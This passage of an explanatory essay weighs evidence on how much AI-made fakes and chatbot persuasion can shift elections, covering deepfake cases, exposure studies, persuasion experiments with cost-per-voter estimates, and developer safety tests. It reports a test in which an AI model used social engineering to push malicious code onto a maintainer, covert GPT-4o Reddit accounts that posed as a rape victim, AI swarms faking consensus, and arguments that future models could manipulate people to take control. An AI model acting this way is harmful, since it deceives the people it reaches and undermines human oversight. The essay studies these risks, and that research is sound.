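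To cost Progressive Slovakia first place, the recording would have had to make about one in eight of the party's potential voters switch to Smer, or more than one in five stay home. These effects are implausibly large for a single recording, since some voters never heard it and others who did were unlikely to believe it.

The polls don't provide much support for the claim either. Smer's clear win looked like a late swing because earlier surveys had suggested a close race, but two exit polls wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead. Exit poll respondents had already voted, so their answers reflected any effect of the recording. The exit polls must have understated Smer's support for some other reason, and the earlier polls may have done the same.

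De Nadal and Jančárik examined the case in 2024 and pointed out that many Slovaks were already receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. The recording may have changed some votes, but, as with the Zinoviev letter, there is no unexposed group of voters for comparison. Even if it persuaded nobody to switch from Šimečka to Fico, it could have strengthened the suspicions of people who already expected the liberals to cheat.

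### A small audience that already agrees

People encounter false content very unevenly, so averages can mislead. Grinberg and colleagues studied the Twitter accounts of more than 16,000 American voters during the 2016 election and found that 1 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to fake news sources. If 100,000 people with that pattern saw false stories a million times in total, the average would be 10 each, but the top 1,000 people would see about 800 each and everyone else about two. The most exposed voters in the study tended to be conservative, older and very interested in politics.

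Exposure to foreign propaganda followed a similar pattern. Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that 1 per cent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts during the 2016 campaign. Strong Republicans saw the most posts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing them and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

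Kapoor and Narayanan argue that additional AI-made false content will mostly reach the same committed partisans, because they are the ones who look for it. They did not measure this. Even if they are right, a forger could still mobilise those partisans, as the petition experiments suggest, and a steady supply of fakes that match their views might harden them.

Paid advertising weakens the argument, since a campaign can target undecided voters. The concentration figures also come from Twitter data collected several years ago. Platforms that recommend posts from strangers, as TikTok does, may spread false content more evenly across users.

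### What happened when Facebook feeds changed

Researchers have also measured how changing what people see on a real platform affects their views. For the 2020 American presidential election, academics ran experiments with Facebook's owner, Meta, that changed the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users for about three months. They published the first results in 2023.

In one experiment with 23,377 people, Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on polarisation, opinions of the candidates or belief in false claims. In another, Guess and colleagues replaced Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, though from a low level, but people's political attitudes did not detectably change. A third experiment removed posts that friends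 had reshared. People saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, but their opinions stayed about the same.

These results count against the idea that a moderate change in exposure quickly changes a population's beliefs. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure, or of changing everyone's feed at once, because each participant's friends and favourite news channels stayed the same. Persuasion is also usually weakest in presidential races. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed used for comparison contained less misinformation than usual.

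### What public counts miss

Much of what people share never appears in public data. Researchers can't count how often people forward a clip on WhatsApp or in a private Telegram group. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues say that the major open platforms also restrict access to audience figures, and that their own totals are almost certainly too low. Private sharing may matter more than its volume suggests, because a clip comes from a friend or relative instead of a stranger. But it could also be as concentrated among committed partisans as public sharing was on Twitter.

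Fabricated text can also reach people through real news outlets. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. The operatives tried to place almost 100 stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said some legitimate outlets had published them. A count of deepfakes on social media would not include the people who read those stories.

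Some fabricated material can have an effect even if it reaches only one person. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite an African leader who contacted Emmanuel Macron after an AI-generated video falsely reported a coup in France.

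## How much synthetic media and AI persuasion add to the threat

A century before a false coup video worried an African leader, the forged Zinoviev letter prompted a formal protest from the Foreign Office. To judge what AI adds, we have to compare it with what forgers, broadcasters and campaigns could already do at each step, from making the material to getting people to act.

### From making a fake to moving a voter

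AI has mainly made fabricated evidence faster and easier to produce. The forger of the *Protocols* had to copy passages from an old satire, and a convincing fake video once required actors or skilled editors. A model can now write text in seconds. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that people running influence operations use AI to produce content quickly and in many languages.

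But making the material may be only a small part of a campaign's costs. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements from Meta that invited people to talk to a political chatbot. Each conversation cost about $3.63 in advertising and $0.05 in computing, so computing made up just over 1 per cent of the total.

Producing more material helps a forger only if people see it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to get an audience. A swarm is a group of AI agents that run many accounts, coordinate with each other and imitate how people behave in groups, which could make a fringe opinion look popular. Russia's Internet Research Agency tried something similar with human staff, apparently with little effect on attitudes. AI makes such an operation cheaper and more adaptable, though Schroeder and colleagues write that its eventual impact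 is "not predetermined".

Making fabricated media realistic and tailoring messages to individuals add less to the threat than many people fear. In the Elizabeth Warren experiment, text deceived as many people as a deepfake did. In the British experiments, giving chatbots information about the person they were trying to persuade made them only slightly more persuasive.

AI's clearest advance over older methods of persuasion is in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI models with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, the models were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. Tadepalli (2026),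 in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the advantage at about 5 points. After coaching, the experts matched a model only when it had to write at human speed and length, so much of its advantage seems to come from providing more information, faster.

In the last of these experiments, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the donations were fractions of a pound, so the result may not generalize to larger gifts.

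A canvasser can hold only so many conversations with voters in a day, and AI largely removes that limit. But Kalla and Broockman found that canvassers change few minds in general elections, so a chatbot could outperform a canvasser in a survey and still have little effect on a general election.

AI does not seem to make persuasion last longer. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57 per cent of a chatbot's effect on immigration attitudes remained after five weeks, compared with 56 per cent for a video of a teacher. The petition experiments can't show whether AI prompts more action than a human making the same appeal.

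AI has also given politicians a more plausible reason to dismiss real recordings. In 1924, a politician could call a letter forged but would have struggled to say that about a film with sound. In experiments so far, this excuse has worked more reliably against written reports than against video.

### A calculation for an electorate

The results from Velez and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what AI persuasion could do to a vote. They treated support for a monthly basic income of $1,500 as a vote in a referendum. One open conversation moved people by 21 percentage points. If 2 per cent of voters had such a conversation, the electorate would move by

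2% × 21 = 0.42 points

Eight weeks with the quietly biased chatbot moved its users by 1 point. If 20 per cent of voters used one, the electorate would move by

20% × 1 = 0.20 points

The 1-point effect in the second result is an average over everyone assigned to the biased chatbot, including the 40 per cent who never encountered the subject, so we should not reduce it again for limited reach. The true effect could be zero, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

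| Scenario | Voters involved (%) | Effect on them (points) | Shift in the electorate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 2 | 21 | 0.42 |
| Open conversation, a month later | 2 | 8 | 0.16 |
| Open conversation, low take-up | 0.2 | 21 | 0.04 |
| Open conversation, high take-up | 20 | 21 | 4.20 |
| Quiet chatbot | 20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Quiet chatbot, top of the interval | 20 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
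| Quiet chatbot, bottom of the interval | 20 | −1.6 | −0.32 |
| Quiet chatbot, used by every voter | 100 | 1 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the effect is assumed to fade as it did in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, where a gain of about 13 points in support for a tuition policy shrank to about 5 after a month.

The estimate for open conversations depends most on how many people take part, which could easily be ten times lower or higher than 2 per cent. When Chen and colleagues offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them, or 0.9 per cent, sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, even showing the advertisement to every voter would not produce conversations with 2 per cent of them. Money is a smaller obstacle, because three million conversations, enough for 2 per cent of an electorate of 150 million, would cost about $11 million at $3.68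 each. American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-made advertisements in 2026.

For the quiet chatbot, the effect on each user matters most, because it could be anything from zero to nearly four times the estimate. The share of people who use the chatbot can grow at most fivefold from 20 per cent.

Both starting estimates are probably too high for a real campaign. The chatbots in the experiment argued against each participant's existing view, but a campaign for one policy would also reach people who already support it and whose votes don't need changing. If half the voters already agree, the shifts fall to about 0.21 and 0.10 points. An opposing campaign using the same tools could cancel much of the remaining shift.

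Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election, where loyalties are stronger, than on basic income. Some contested issues also come up less often. On their platform, 0.3 per cent of conversations were about immigration and 0.04 per cent about abortion, compared with 1.8 per cent about economic problems.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with an ordinary online video advertisement. The version published in 2026 gives $48 to $75 for the chatbot, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026). A persuaded voter here means one extra person who still supports a policy about a month later, which is easier to achieve than getting someone to change party.

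The chatbot estimate assumes that 5 people in every 100 who have a conversation remain persuaded. With recruitment through Meta, the cost is

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

Recruiting people through a paid survey site costs $2.39 per conversation, which gives the lower estimate of $48.

Chen and colleagues assumed the same 5-point effect for the video, but only when people watched it in a survey. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would remain when people saw an advertisement in ordinary life. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. They used 1 per cent for the video, because field studies usually find very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect. An advertisement that costs $0.05 per viewing would therefore persuade one viewer in 2,000, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

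| Share of the survey effect that remains in ordinary life | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement 1%, chatbot 100% (original assumptions) | $100 | $48–74 |
| Advertisement 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | about $340–530 |

The chatbot's price advantage therefore depends on treating the two methods differently. There is some reason to do this, since people who choose to start a conversation may pay more attention than people waiting for an advertisement to end. But the transcripts suggested that people recruited through Meta were less engaged or less persuadable than paid survey participants. Under the original assumptions, the advertisement could also cost much less than $100. Chen and colleagues used the $50 per thousand viewings that practitioners reported from the 2024 election, but Google's listed prices were $2.70 to $8.10, which would lower the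 cost to between $5 and $16.

In the 2026 comparison of frontier models, newer models moved opinion on immigration about one and a half times as much as a video did. If that advantage lasted, it would cut the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter by about a third.

Reaching enough people is a separate problem. The survey site had about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign there could persuade about 5,500 voters. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults might persuade 57,000, but only if the rest responded like the first 8,253. They warn that 57,000 may be an upper limit, partly because people may respond more readily to a university's advertisement than to a campaign's.

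### The dispute over alarm

The World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the greatest global risk in 2024 and 2025 and the second greatest in 2026, according to American Values' *Can Democracy Survive the Age of AI?*. Some researchers consider this alarm excessive. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that AI did not have the large effects people predicted on the 2024 elections and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak and colleagues, 2024) argues that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small group who look for it.

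In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. A persuader must first get someone's attention, which an experimenter can pay for. Tadepalli points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if they worked as well in ordinary life as in experiments, we should see the effects.

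This last argument counts against large effects but not small ones. A campaign could shift an electorate by 0.42 points without anyone noticing, because a poll would need more than 50,000 respondents to have a margin of error that small. Evidence from 2024 is also becoming outdated, because models have become more persuasive and campaigns now spend far more on AI-made material. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is better evidence for the sceptics, because it used 2026 models and tested directly for a small effect.

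Some evidence of AI persuasion also comes from outside paid experiments. Linch describes a covert study by researchers in Zurich, who used GPT-4o to run accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98 per cent of human users did. Some pretended to have relevant personal experience, including one that posed as a rape victim. The study shows that a model can persuade unsuspecting people, but these people had asked for opposing arguments.

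Ecker and colleagues were more worried in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (2024), citing the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol that followed. This is a strong example of the harm a falsehood can do, but it is weak evidence of what AI adds, because a sitting president and sympathetic broadcasters spread the claim without needing synthetic media.

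Schroeder and colleagues focus on what AI may do next. The team includes several researchers who have measured AI persuasion in experiments, among them Pennycook, Rand and Summerfield, so people who know the experimental evidence well also take the threat seriously. An AI swarm could keep trying to influence a community for months, which a study of one conversation can't test. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, similarly argues that the danger comes more from large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding information than from psychological profiling.

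The sceptics can answer that people's reading time is limited however much material AI produces, which is a good reply to predictions based on volume alone. It is less convincing against a swarm of accounts that gain followers and make it seem that everyone in a group agrees, because those accounts might succeed in getting people's attention. A field experiment could measure this by comparing online communities with and without such accounts, but the Zurich study shows the ethical problem with doing it secretly.

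Simon also worries, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, that AI could steadily erode trust in institutions even if it changes few votes. The electorate calculation would not include that harm because it counts only movement towards one side.

### Harms that an average can hide

A small average shift can decide a close election. If 0.42 per cent of a million voters switch from the leading side to the other, those 4,200 switches narrow the gap by 8,400 votes. Velez and colleagues note that even an effect as small as the quiet chatbot's could matter in such a race. Rain or an ordinary leaflet could matter too, so small effects should be taken seriously, but this is not evidence that AI's effects are unusually dangerous.

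Local elections may be more exposed. *Tailored Truths* (2025) warns that cheap AI persuasion lets small groups influence council elections, where turnout is about 15 per cent. In a town with 20,000 registered voters, that is 3,000 votes, and 31 people changing sides would overturn a 60-vote margin. At $74 each, persuading them would cost about $2,300, or about $16,000 if only 14 per cent of the survey effect remained. Those figures come from experiments on policies, and views of candidates may be harder or easier to change. A fake video might do particular damage to a little-known local candidate, as one did to the invented politician in Dan's experiment.

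A forgery in a crisis may need to deceive people for only a few hours. Fading effects and corrections limit persuasion over weeks, but they offer little protection if an official orders an attack or a crowd gathers before anyone has checked a clip. With AI, a forger can produce video of a supposed event almost as soon as a rumour starts. The deepfake experiments tested ordinary citizens answering surveys, so they give little idea of how officials would react under time pressure.

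Surveys can also miss persuasion that leads to violence. In a country of 50 million adults, a campaign that drew one adult in 100,000 into a violent group would add 500 members, but a survey would have to detect a rise of 0.001 percentage points. AISI cites reports that extremist groups are using AI to expand recruitment. Tech Policy Press' *How AI is reshaping election information ahead of the 2026 US midterms* quotes an elections expert on threats of violence against election officials that stem from misinformation, some of it supported by AI. Older media could also coordinate killers, as RTLM's broadcasts did in Rwanda, but a chatbot can answer each potential recruit privately. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the Christchurch Call Foundation has begun testing chatbots for this risk and has examined 11 of them.

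Someone with a specific aim may need to persuade only one person. AISI describes a test in which an AI model working on a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering to try to get a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that future models could become better at manipulation than any human and use that skill to help take control from people. That would require abilities beyond those measured so far, and experiments on average voters can't show whether it will happen.

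Like a broadcaster, a company that owns a widely used chatbot already has an audience, so it avoids the forger's main problem of finding one.

Such a company would risk exposure. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers have become more political. Auditors would have more to find if a company steered users towards the left or right on many subjects. Pushing harder might also drive users away. When Velez and colleagues used a separate AI model to predict which replies users would prefer, it scored openly persuasive replies 0.41 SD below the quiet ones. These commercial restraints would be much weaker if a government controlled the only chatbot its citizens could use, as the Nazis controlled German radio.

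### What developers and regulators test

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. It set a "critical capability level", a threshold for models manipulative enough that someone could misuse them to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that its tests include human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory and says it has tested models including Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation. The threshold concerns direct interactions between people and AI. In the company's published experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants were already in a conversation with the model, so the results measure how persuasive the model was but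 not how many people it would reach.

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* states that the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet a Californian law and other requirements, also covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test of how well the model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of the model with reduced safety training did better than Claude Opus 5 but slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. This test covers more of a propagandist's work than a single conversation does, but because the campaign is simulated, it doesn't measure whether real people would be persuaded.

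Some tests of AI persuasion involve no people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether AI models could change the opinion of another model, o4-mini, which played a voter. Nearly all succeeded more than half the time, and more capable models tended to do better. These results may be useful for comparing models, but they can't show how many human voters would listen or change their minds.

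OpenAI bans the use of its services for covert influence operations, fake social media profiles and political propaganda, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. The value of such a ban depends on whether the company can detect violations. Chen and colleagues criticised OpenAI's 2024 assessment of its o1 model for relying on how persuasive raters thought the messages were, which is a poor guide to whether messages change minds.

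The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a broader approach. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the code as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and say the chapter covers only the most advanced models. Companies that sign up to that chapter must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and estimate how likely and severe each would be, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must also write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world. A realistic scenario for mass manipulation would have to include reach, but a requirement to write scenarios is weaker than a requirement to measure reach.

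In the last week of September 2026, about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation, according to figures published by Anthropic and cited by Velez and colleagues. A developer could turn such counts into a test of reach by copying a method from the field experiment, in which Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations with the persuasive instructions switched on and counted how often the chatbot would have raised basic income.
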